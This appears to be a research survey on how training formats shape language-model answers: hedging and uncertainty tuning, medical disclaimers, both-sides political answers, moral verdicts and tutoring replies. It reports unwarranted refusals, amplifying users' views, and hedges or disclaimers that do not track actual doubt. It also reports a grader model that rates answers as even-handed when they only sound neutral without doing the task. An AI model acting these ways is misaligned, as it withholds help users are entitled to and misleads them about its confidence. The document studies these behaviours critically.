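Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, use the effect to stop competitors from copying a model. They adjust the model's internal activity so that it answers in one of four styles: informal thinking aloud, heavy jargon, a digression about an irrelevant problem, or a false start that it later corrects. The answers stayed mostly correct, but models trained on a mixture of the styles lost about 6% to 11% of accuracy on GSM8K. Digressions did the most harm on that benchmark, lowering one trained model's accuracy by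 up to 32%, even though the original model was most accurate in that style.

Using a program to swap words and reorder sentences did not undo the damage, but having a language model rewrite the answers did. The model was instructed to keep every fact and calculation, remove irrelevant remarks and write plainly. The original answers therefore still contained the useful content, but in a form that the students learned from poorly. Digressions and false starts affect content as well as style, since they add irrelevant or wrong material.

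### Facts and invented details

Templates seem to have less effect on knowledge than on maths. LLaMA-2-13B's scores on two sets of multiple-choice questions changed little after ReAlign training. The largest reported gain was with Open-Platypus, where the average score rose from 39.65 to 41.35, and a GPT-4 rating of factual accuracy rose from 5.1 to 5.5 out of 10.

ReAlign also used search results to rewrite some of these answers, so the format doesn't explain all of the gains. Without the search results, the knowledge average was 40.6 and the factuality rating 5.3, roughly halfway between the other scores. The small gain in general answer quality, from 6.18 to 6.24, disappeared. Some of the remaining gains may come from facts that GPT-3.5 added from its own training.

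In one experiment, rewriting 5% of the answers in the Alpaca dataset produced 67% of the gain in general quality that came from using all the rewritten answers, which made up 29.9% of the dataset. The researchers take this as a sign that a model needs little data to learn a format. But the full gain was only from 5.17 to 5.44 on a ten-point scale, and the scores came from judge models, which may favor structured answers. Knowledge scores followed a different pattern and kept improving as the share of rewritten answers grew.

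Fine-tuning a model on long answers can make its factual errors more common. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) describes Llama 2 models that learned to write at length from LIMA's detailed examples. The models often began with correct facts and invented more when they ran out. The researchers had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA answers and trained another copy of the model on the short versions. Its answers had less depth but scored higher for factual accuracy and helpfulness.

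Part of the improvement probably comes from shorter answers containing fewer claims that could be wrong. This is still an effect on content, because a convention of long answers gives the reader more detail on subjects the model handles well but produces made-up details on subjects it handles poorly.

Some of the false material came from the training examples. When asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one model reused material from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Experts examined 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases from fully retrained models and judged that 87% came from training examples about similar concepts. The figure was 13.9% for models trained with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. If the experts were roughly right about where the phrases came from, a model can pick up fragments of content from its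 examples along with their form, and the risk depends heavily on the training method.

### The range of answers

Correct answers can still lack variety. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether format narrows the range of what models write. It studied chat templates, the markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. Unlike the templates discussed so far, chat templates don't prescribe any moves in the answer. But the markers surround every example answer in training, so a model may learn to associate them with the assistant's usual way of writing.

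Yun and colleagues gave five tuned models nine tasks, including explaining things, finishing stories and recommending books, once with the chat markers and once with only the request. For most tasks, they collected ten answers to each of 512 requests and turned each answer into a list of numbers, e, that represents its meaning. Their diversity score is the average over all pairs of answers to the same request of

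1 − cos(e_i, e_j),

which is zero for two answers with the same representation and grows as their meanings diverge. For open requests such as "recommend a book", they instead measured the entropy of the titles or topics in 1,024 answers.

The markers reduced diversity in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. Llama 3 8B's story endings scored 0.19 for diversity with the markers and 0.38 without them, and the entropy of its book recommendations was 1.49 with them and 4.03 without. A higher sampling temperature made answers more varied in both conditions, but less so with the markers. Asking for creativity increased diversity on some tasks but lowered the entropy of a smaller Llama model's book recommendations from 2.15 to 0.95.

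More varied answers can be worse, because a model prompted without its usual chat markers may also fail to stay on task. Yun and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with chat markers and tested it with and without them. It solved 39.4% of GSM8K problems with the markers and 23.9% without. On 805 general requests, a reward model also scored the answers written with the markers higher.

Another version of the model did well on both quality and variety. Yun and colleagues trained this version on the same data but left the markers out of both training and use. It solved 43.6% of the GSM8K problems, and its general answers scored better than those of the model that used markers throughout. Its answers were also more varied on most tasks, though not on book recommendations. Much of the drop in quality therefore came from using the model in a format it wasn't trained on, rather than from the missing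 markers.

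## Effects on expressed uncertainty

A format can change how certain an answer sounds without changing its facts. "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is probably the capital" name the same city, but only the second gives a reader a reason to check. That helps if the model is unsure. If the model adds "probably" to every answer because its training examples did, the word reflects the genre of those examples rather than the model's uncertainty.

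The routine disclaimer is the clearest example of a hedge that a genre requires. A medical answer may end with a reminder that the model is not a doctor, whether the question was about a rare drug interaction or a minor cut. Researchers have to compare many answers to tell whether a hedge reflects doubt or follows a convention.

### Faithfulness and calibration

The confidence a model expresses is faithful if it matches how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked again, and calibrated if it matches how often such answers are right.

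Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, measure faithfulness with two numbers between 0 and 1. The confidence C(a) of a claim a is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it. The decisiveness D(a) is how certain the wording sounds, as rated by a judge model. For an answer with n claims,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |D(a) − C(a)|.

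Calibration compares decisiveness with accuracy instead. It applies only to groups of answers, because a single claim is simply right or wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and would repeat each answer nine times out of ten, but only 40 of the answers are right, perhaps because its pretraining text repeated some popular mistakes. Suppose also that readers take "very likely" to mean 85% and "possible" to mean 45%. Neither phrase then meets both standards:

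| Phrase in every answer | Gap from consistency (90%) | Gap from accuracy (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Very likely" (85%) | 5 points | 45 points |
| "Possible" (45%) | 45 points | 5 points |

When a model is more confident in a claim than it should be, no wording can be both faithful to its confidence and well calibrated. "Very likely" would match the model's confidence but overstate how often such claims are true, while "possible" would be well calibrated but understate the model's confidence. A developer who wants both has to correct the model's mistaken beliefs.

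Readers also disagree about how much confidence a phrase conveys. For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Terranova, Birch and Ross asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that an expression could convey. In English, the two bounds were 23 percentage points apart on average. Japanese speakers gave lower values to high-certainty expressions than speakers of the other six languages did, so a phrase that conveys the right confidence in English may need a stronger or weaker counterpart in another language.

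### Hedges in ordinary answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied how five open models hedge without being asked. They posed 142 factual questions in full and again with a key detail missing, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When a detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

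Wrong answers were hard to identify from their wording, and 75.3% of them had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%). But a reader given one right and one wrong answer would identify the wrong one by wording alone only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% and 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. The system prompt may have discouraged such remarks by asking for accurate and concise answers. GPT-3.5 removed a remark of this kind when it rewrote the maths answer about three-digit numbers.

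Some models' hedges track their accuracy more closely than this. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that one Qwen model's claims were right 79.9% of the time when it used wording such as "I am confident", 41.7% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% with "not sure" or "possibly". However, 67% of its answers contained no such wording, and those were right 58.7% of the time.

Training can also make hedges more common as a matter of style. Graders often dislike uncertain wording, but preference training on a judge model's ratings made LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the model's use of "seems to" and its variants rose from 100 to 407 occurrences across three test sets, while "appears to" roughly doubled. More hedging helps readers only if the new hedges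 fall mainly on doubtful claims.

### Teaching a model to report its own doubt

Eikema and colleagues tried to make hedges depend on the model's doubt with a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). It builds training examples from a model's own answers and needs no answer key:

1. Ask the model each question ten times, sampling at random. Greedy decoding would return the same answer every time and hide any doubt.
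2. Estimate the confidence of each answer from the other nine. If three of them contradict it, its confidence is 6/9, or 0.67.
3. Look up a phrase for that number in a table based on research into how people interpret such words. The table runs from "impossible" (up to 0.10) through "possible" (0.40 to 0.55) and "likely" (0.55 to 0.70) to "certain" (above 0.90).
4. Add the phrase to the answer. In one version, a second model works it into the sentence. In the other, a fixed sentence such as "It is likely" goes at the end.
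5. Fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers.

In the version with a closing sentence, every answer ends with the same template, and only the word for the degree of confidence changes.

The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about matters such as who directed a film. They scored faithfulness by averaging over ten confidence levels, from answers the model almost never repeats to answers it almost always repeats. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5 on this measure, because it does well at the high levels and badly at the low ones. The table shows the results for OLMo 2 13B on PopQA and two question sets that were not used in training:

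| OLMo 2 13B | Faithfulness: PopQA / Natural Questions / TriviaQA | Accuracy: PopQA / Natural Questions / TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 / 0.53 / 0.53 | 23.6% / 44.7% / 66.1% |
| Prompt that asks for hedges | 0.58 / 0.60 / 0.59 | 24.9% / 48.0% / 69.2% |
| FUT, phrase within the sentence | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.77 | 21.9% / 41.4% / 65.7% |
| FUT, phrase at the end | 0.73 / 0.74 / 0.74 | 23.1% / 41.1% / 64.9% |

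Asking for hedges in the prompt barely improved faithfulness, while FUT improved it a great deal but lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.6 points.

Accuracy could stay the same even if the model switched from one set of wrong answers to another, so Eikema and colleagues also compared the answers themselves. They sampled 20 answers per question before and after training, grouped them by meaning, and calculated the total variation distance between the two distributions:

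½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|.

Here p(c) and q(c) are the shares of answers with meaning c before and after training. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no meaning in common. The distance after FUT was only slightly larger than the chance difference between two batches of answers from the untrained model. With the phrase at the end, the distance was smaller than that produced by changing the prompt. The grouping of answers by meaning agreed only moderately with grouping by hand on ten test questions.

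This is the most direct evidence so far that training can change one part of an answer and leave another almost unchanged. The model named the same directors as before but expressed different degrees of confidence in them. The result supports the surface view for the names but not for the whole answer, because readers now learn which names are guesses.

The comparison also does not detect a serious change in meaning. The model that grouped the answers was told to ignore expressions of uncertainty, so it would treat "Bryan Elsley directed the film" and "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley directed the film" as the same answer. The accuracy measure checked only whether the right name appeared in the text. But a reader would take the second sentence to mean that somebody else probably directed the film. The fixed table turned many tentative guesses into denials like this one, and when the phrase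 was placed within the sentence, 54% of the trained model's PopQA answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible". A model whose guesses are spread over many directors does have low confidence in each, but a person in that position would say "I don't know, but perhaps it was Elsley".

### Whether uncertainty words keep their meaning

A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative if it used the word consistently, because users or developers could learn what it meant. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested for such consistency in seven models on seven question sets. They defined a phrase's meaning as the accuracy of the answers that use it, so if a model's answers with "fairly certain" are right 80% of the time, the phrase means 80% for that model.

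The researchers used one part of a question set to learn what phrases such as "fairly certain" meant, and those meanings predicted accuracy on the rest of the set with an average error of 8.2 percentage points. On a different question set, the error rose to 17.7 points, slightly worse than the 16.6 points from asking the models for a percentage. Answers with the same phrase tended to be more accurate on question sets where the model did well overall. The phrase therefore partly reflected how easy the questions were, and someone who doesn't know how hard a question is for the model cannot tell from the phrase how likely the answer is to be correct.

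Even the order of the phrases varied from set to set, with an average rank correlation between sets of only 0.21 (1 would mean the same order every time). If "likely" beat "possibly" on one set, the order could easily reverse on another. Stronger models were more consistent.

These figures concern calibration. For faithfulness, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, defined a phrase's meaning as the model's average consistency when using it. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. As with calibration, meanings were less stable across question sets than within one. The order of the phrases looked much more stable than in the calibration results, with rank correlations of at least 0.68 for most models.

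However, Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it did not fall for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Most of these models could apparently separate claims that need a hedge from claims that don't, but their choice between "likely", "possibly" and "I think" meant little. Both studies prompted the models to express uncertainty, so everyday answers may be even less consistent.

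### Uncertainty marks in the training text

*It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a corpus that includes expressions of uncertainty from the start of a model's training. Language models wrote its almost 80 billion tokens from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The examples are already written as questions and answers, so models trained on SYNTH need no separate instruction tuning. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a corpus in which every question has a confident answer would teach a model to always answer.

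Most answers come with a reasoning trace in a kind of shorthand, where a filled circle marks a certain claim and an empty circle an uncertain one. The researchers asked four models trained on SYNTH what they knew about various Wikipedia topics. They sorted the traces by which kind of mark was more common, then checked each fact in the answers against Wikipedia:

| Model | Supported facts, mostly certain marks | Supported facts, mostly uncertain marks |
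|---|---|---|
| 56 million parameters | 17% | 17% |
| 350 million parameters | 35% | 25% |
| 600 million parameters | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion parameters, 1 billion active at a time | 50% | 41% |

In three of the four models, the marks predicted factual precision, though only weakly in the 600-million-parameter model. These three also stated about 15% to 20% fewer facts when the marks were mostly uncertain. The fourth and smallest model stated slightly fewer facts too, but their accuracy did not change.

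The marks of doubt a model learns from its training text can therefore be informative, at least when the marks in that text depend on the claims they accompany. The experiment doesn't show that the marks made the answers more accurate. When the researchers retrained the 600-million-parameter model without traces, its accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, but leaving out the traces removed all the reasoning along with the marks. The marks also appear only in the trace, so a user who sees only the answer would miss them.

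### Medical disclaimers come and go

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models released between 2022 and 2025 included disclaimers in their answers to 500 patient questions. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the size of the initial drop is uncertain.

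Disclaimers could disappear within a few months from models released under the same product name. When the researchers showed versions of GPT-4o a mammogram, the May 2024 version gave a disclaimer 11.7% of the time, the August version 1.7%, and the November version never. Rates also differed between companies that year. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers to medical questions, compared with 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without access to the companies' training records, the researchers could not tell which changes were responsible.

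Models had largely stopped stating their own limits, but they still made the move of referring patients elsewhere. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave four models 227 real patient queries in July 2025, and 97% of the answers recommended consulting a professional. Sharma and colleagues had found no disclaimers in Grok 3's answers, yet 89% of its answers in this study contained an explicit or urgent referral. The two groups used different questions, but their results probably differ mainly because Sharma and colleagues did not count "consult your physician" as a disclaimer.

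All four models also made their referrals more urgent when the symptoms were more urgent, so the referrals gave readers information that a fixed closing sentence could not.

Other results suggest that disclaimers have not declined uniformly. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave a health disclaimer in every answer to written questions about back pain and in none of their answers about images. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that disclaimers depended more on the chatbot and the date than on the patient's complaint, which makes them a poor indicator of the patient's risk.

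Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, looked for a link between disclaimers and risk. They described ten eye problems to each model five times and judged whether each answer could cause harm. DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer in all five answers about a scratched cornea, which were all potentially harmful, but also in all five about dry eye, none of which were. Across the ten problems, how often it gave disclaimers had almost no relation to how often its answers were potentially harmful. ChatGPT-4o gave disclaimers slightly less often on problems where more of its answers were potentially harmful, although ten problems are too few to establish a weak trend.

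Disclaimers may not change what readers do, either. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) surveyed 115 people about 15 invented chatbot answers to health problems. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, and participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. The answers also differed in accuracy and other respects, so the survey could not isolate the effect of a disclaimer.

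### A rule that every answer must hedge

The figures from Sadi and colleagues can be used to estimate how much information a uniform hedging rule would destroy. Over both versions of their questions, about 44% of the models' answers were wrong, including 64% of the hedged answers and 40% of the unhedged ones. If we measure uncertainty by entropy, as with the move sequences earlier, a reader starts with 0.99 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and knowing whether it is hedged removes about 0.02 bits.

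The hedges indicate very little about whether an answer is wrong, and a rule that put a hedge in every answer would make them indicate nothing. Hedged answers would then be wrong 44% of the time, the same as answers in general. A ban on hedges would also leave readers without this information. If the rule covered only medical answers, a hedge would only indicate that the question was medical, which readers already knew. A model also could not learn when to hedge from such examples, just as it could not learn when a warning is needed from how-to answers that all contain one.

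Requiring a statement of confidence in every answer need not have this effect, as long as the stated confidence can vary. FUT adds a closing sentence about confidence to every answer, yet it improved faithfulness because the confidence word in that sentence depended on how well the model's own repeated answers agreed. Human annotators who write example answers have no such measure of the model's confidence. When they write "probably", they are usually reporting their own doubt, so a model trained on their answers may learn to hedge where the annotators were unsure rather than where it is unsure itself.

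## Effects on stance and on how the reader is addressed

A hedge weakens one claim, but a format can also keep an answer from taking any position at all. The most familiar case is the answer that lists arguments on both sides and leaves the decision to the user. In this invented example, a user has asked whether their town should ban cars from its centre:

| Sentence | Move | Stance |
|---|---|---|
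| Car-free centres are a complex and much-debated topic. | Declaring the question open | Neutral |
| Supporters point to cleaner air and safer streets. | Reporting one side | Gives the claim to others |
| Critics worry about access for disabled residents. | Reporting the other side | Gives the claim to others |
| Both sides raise valid points. | Rating the sides as equal | Approves of both |
| Ultimately, the right choice depends on your town's priorities. | Handing back the decision | Declines to conclude |

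The second and third sentences commit the model to very little, because they attribute their claims to supporters and critics. The other three would fit almost any topic, and a model could write them without knowing anything about towns or cars. But in those three the model itself claims that the question is open, that the two sides are about equally strong, and that the rest is a matter of priorities.

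For the car ban, all of that may be true. If the user had asked whether astronauts landed on the moon, the same format would produce "Supporters point to the rocks the astronauts brought back" and "Critics point to the flag that seems to wave". Both sentences accurately report what people say, but the answer would still mislead the reader, because the format's opening and closing present a question as open even when the evidence has settled it.

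Many political questions involve both facts and values. Economists can study whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, but whether higher pay is worth some lost jobs depends on what people value. An answer that gives one sentence to each side doesn't show which part of the disagreement evidence could resolve.

### Judging and advising

Models take sides when a prompt demands a verdict, but often a different side from the one they take when it doesn't. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured this using 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The standard prompt asked four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) to give a verdict on each post and then explain it. The five possible verdicts were that the narrator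 was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, no one was, or the post gave too little information.

The researchers then changed the form of the task for a smaller sample. In one version the explanation came before the verdict, and in another they moved the same instructions to the system prompt. In a third, the models received only the post and could answer however they liked. Another model then sorted their answers into the five verdicts.

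On 100 unedited posts, dropping the instructions that forced the models to choose a verdict changed 55.0% of the verdicts. By comparison, running the same prompt three times gave inconsistent verdicts about 8% of the time. Across the sample, verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2% without the instructions, and 21.0% of the open answers to unedited posts gave no verdict. The open answers mostly offered support and practical advice, although people write these posts to ask for a judgment.

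There are reasons to be cautious about the 55% figure. Two people who checked 100 of the sorted answers agreed only moderately on the five verdicts (a kappa of 0.57), though they agreed better on whether the answer blamed the narrator at all (0.76). The sample also contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, whereas more than half the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party. Those verdicts were the most stable, so the verdict on a typical post would probably change less often. The experiment also removed the list of verdicts and the order to judge together, so we can't tell from it which of the two mattered.

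Putting the explanation first is a cleaner test of form, because the models still had to choose from the same list. It changed 22.8% of verdicts and made the models slightly less likely to put all the blame on one party (67.2% of verdicts, down from 71.0%). But moving the instructions to the system prompt changed almost as many (22.5%), so much of the effect may come from a general sensitivity to prompts. Four models that write out long reasoning before answering were also affected, changing 19.4% of their verdicts across the different forms.

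The genre of the request also affected the verdicts. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the forum's jargon, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?", 21.3% of verdicts changed. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3%, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits such as adding a remark about the weather. They concede that a retelling can subtly alter who seems responsible. They also report that third-person stories got more confident explanations, but the shift was too small for a reader to notice, at 0.082 words of certainty or doubt per 100 words, or about one word in 1,200.

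There is less evidence on political questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticizes tests such as the Political Compass for relying on multiple-choice questions, which cover only a small part of how people use chatbots. It does not compare a model's multiple-choice answers with its open-ended ones, so the size of any difference remains unknown.

### Which stage of training sets the position

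If a prompt can change a model's position, so can the examples it learned from. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed the positions of four small base models (3 to 8 billion parameters) through training. (Mehar Bhatia, the first author, is not the genre analyst Vijay Bhatia.) At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic. For each stance s, the drift is

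M_s = (average probability of s after training) − (average probability of s before training).

The researchers compared training on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and a chatbot, with training on Alpaca, the model-written set that ReAlign also used. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and this probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer (+0.01) but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15.

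The models copied the stances in their training examples. Among examples similar to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote its answers and tended toward neutral, refusal-like replies. WildChat and Alpaca are general instruction-tuning sets that nobody designed to teach political positions, but models learn positions from them along with the format.

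The researchers then applied three methods of preference training. They conclude that this training changed positions little or not at all, which is slightly stronger than their figures support. No stance on abortion moved by more than 0.13, but support on climate change rose by 0.20 with the PPO method and by 0.27 with SimPO.

Standard preference data gives a weak signal about positions because the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in length, tone or style but take much the same stance. To give a stronger signal, researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised Llama's support on immigration by 0.53, while SimPO raised it by only 0.15. PPO had no effect, probably because it penalizes a model for moving away from its instruction-tuned version. When the opposing answer was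 preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

So the example answers had more effect in the usual set-up, but preference training can have as much effect if the answers it compares disagree. It is unclear from the study whether this holds for the largest models. However, Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post in which Josh Engels and others report a similar pattern in the safety behavior of Google's Gemini.

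The word "values" in the study's title also covers both a model's opinions and the genre it answers in, which the measurement can't separate. A model that has learned to answer every contested question by listing both sides will score as neutral, whatever it would answer if pressed. The drift toward neutrality after WildChat training may therefore come from learning this genre rather than from a change of opinion, though a user who asks only once would see the same reply either way.

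### Essays without a writer or a reader

A text can be impersonal without being neutral. Feng Jiang and Ken Hyland, whose categories of stance and engagement appeared earlier, compared 145 essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics, including fox hunting, boxing and the lottery. Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, counted the ways writers mark their own attitude, and Jiang and Hyland (2024), in *Does ChatGPT write like a student?*, counted the ways they address readers:

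| Feature, per 1,000 words | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 7.46 | 21.25 |
| Boosters | 3.05 | 9.88 |
| Attitude markers | 1.68 | 3.22 |
| Self-mention | 0.08 | 3.20 |
| Mentions of the reader ("you", "we") | 2.20 | 6.39 |
| Directives ("consider", "we need to") | 1.84 | 6.12 |
| Appeals to shared knowledge ("of course") | 1.28 | 1.59 |
| Questions | 0.08 | 1.72 |
| Personal asides | 0.00 | 1.17 |

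The students' mentions of the reader may be even more frequent, since a second table in the engagement study implies about 10 per 1,000 words. The gap in hedges is probably smaller than it looks. "Would" makes up more than a third of the students' hedges, and in an essay about banning boxing it often just describes what a ban would lead to. Excluding "would", the students hedged nearly twice as often as GPT-4 instead of nearly three times as often.

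GPT-4 made about as many demands using "must" as the students did (83 and 84), but it wrote "I" only once, while the students wrote it 243 times. A typical GPT-4 sentence is "Public policy and regulatory frameworks must be developed with an emphasis on inclusivity", which leaves out who holds this view and who should do the work. One student, writing about fertility treatment, asks whether people should have the right to "buy" themselves a baby and replies, "I think so." It is easier for a reader to disagree with that student than with a duty that nobody in particular seems to be asserting.

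Jiang and Hyland attribute the difference to the text GPT-4 learned from and to the way it predicts the next word. Prediction alone is a weak explanation, because base models also predict the next word, yet the register studies by Reinhart and by Milička found their writing closer to human writing than that of tuned models. The prompt may also have contributed. For the topic of transport, Jiang and Hyland told the model that it was competent in academic writing and asked it for 16 persuasive essays at once. The student and GPT-4 essays also come from different periods, since some of the students wrote about the 1994 opening of the Channel Tunnel as a future event.

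The researchers point out that more engagement does not make an essay better. These students, perhaps because they were inexperienced, used more stance markers than appear in published research articles. In other genres, though, writers are expected to address the reader.

### Answering a pupil's mistake

A tutor who responds to a wrong answer can explain the error or ask a question that lets the pupil find it. In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025) studied 296 conversations in which a pupil had made a mistake in maths. An expert tutor and seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, replied to each mistake, and a novice tutor replied to 76 of them, for 2,444 replies in all.

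The models generally pressed less than the expert, both for an accurate answer and for the pupil's reasoning. Their replies were longer, more polite and harder to read. One of the human replies that pressed hardest for reasoning was "Why are you adding 10mph?" One of the models' replies praised the pupil's progress and suggested tackling the next challenge together, but did not ask the pupil to think about the mistake. The study also measured how often tutors restated what the pupil had said, but the paper is inconsistent about whether models did this more or less than the expert.

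These results depend on a classifier that scored each reply for each move. When the researchers checked it against human labels, a reply that people had labeled as pressing for reasoning scored higher than one they hadn't about 79% of the time. For pressing for accuracy, the figure was only 61%, and guessing would give 50%. The finding about reasoning is therefore more reliable than the one about accuracy.

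Annotators also rated whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and made clear what to do next. The larger models were rated close to the expert. Within the same conversation, replies that pressed for accuracy or reasoning tended to get higher ratings, and more polite replies got slightly lower ones. Length made no detectable difference. But the rating scheme has no category for who does the thinking, so a reply that explains everything can score well. The study didn't measure what pupils learned, so it can't show whether the missing questions matter.

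A training set that answers every mistake with praise, a correction and an explanation would teach the same habit, because no example leaves the pupil to work out the correction. The both-sides answer has the opposite problem, since it leaves the decision to the user even when the user needed an answer.

### Rules on political balance

A model's political neutrality is partly company policy. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, had the defaults "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". A February 2025 revision encouraged thoughtful answers to sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda", according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Another rule in the revision, which thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, was to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. These wordings all predate the reorganization of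 October 2026.

In October 2025, OpenAI described a political bias test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five versions of each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checks answers for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side where several legitimate views exist, and refusing without a good reason. A political "I think so" like the student's therefore counts as a fault. Presenting opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and amplifying the user's view were among the most common faults in the models tested.

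Anthropic has similar rules. According to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would accept. Anthropic puts such instructions in the system prompt and also trains Claude by rewarding answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as either conservative or liberal.

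The argument for such rules is that they are fair to users who disagree with one another. Newspaper readers can choose another columnist, but people of every party use the same few chatbots. Anthropic argues that a model fails to respect users' independence if it makes a better case for one side or won't engage with some arguments. Companies also have their own reasons, since a balanced answer protects them from charges of bias whether or not it helps the user. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's post appeared while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

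The main argument against requiring a balanced form is that it can create false balance, as in the moon-landing example. A commenter on thezvi's post about the first Model Spec called vague both-sidesism a common habit of institutions that don't want to look biased, and said it isn't good enough when the stakes are high. Both companies' rules allow for this objection. Anthropic asks for several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus" and requires factual accuracy on every topic, while OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where several legitimate views exist.

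These exceptions are harder to train than to write, because a model has to learn from examples which questions are settled. The rules can also conflict. If one party disputes a well-established fact, a model that states the fact plainly may sound like a supporter of the other party, but the trait about not being identifiable as a supporter of either party discourages this.

A model can treat users fairly without giving both sides in every answer, though. Anthropic's own test, for example, uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite political sides, such as two requests for persuasive essays. A model is even-handed if it helps equally well with both. The test separately measures whether an answer acknowledges opposing views, partly by looking for words such as "however" and "although".

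| Model (2025) | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Grok 4 and Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views about equally often, but Grok was far more even-handed. A model can treat users fairly without acknowledging opposing views, by writing a good one-sided essay for each of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, graded the answers, which mostly concerned US politics. Graders from different companies gave broadly similar results, but according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral without doing what the user had asked.

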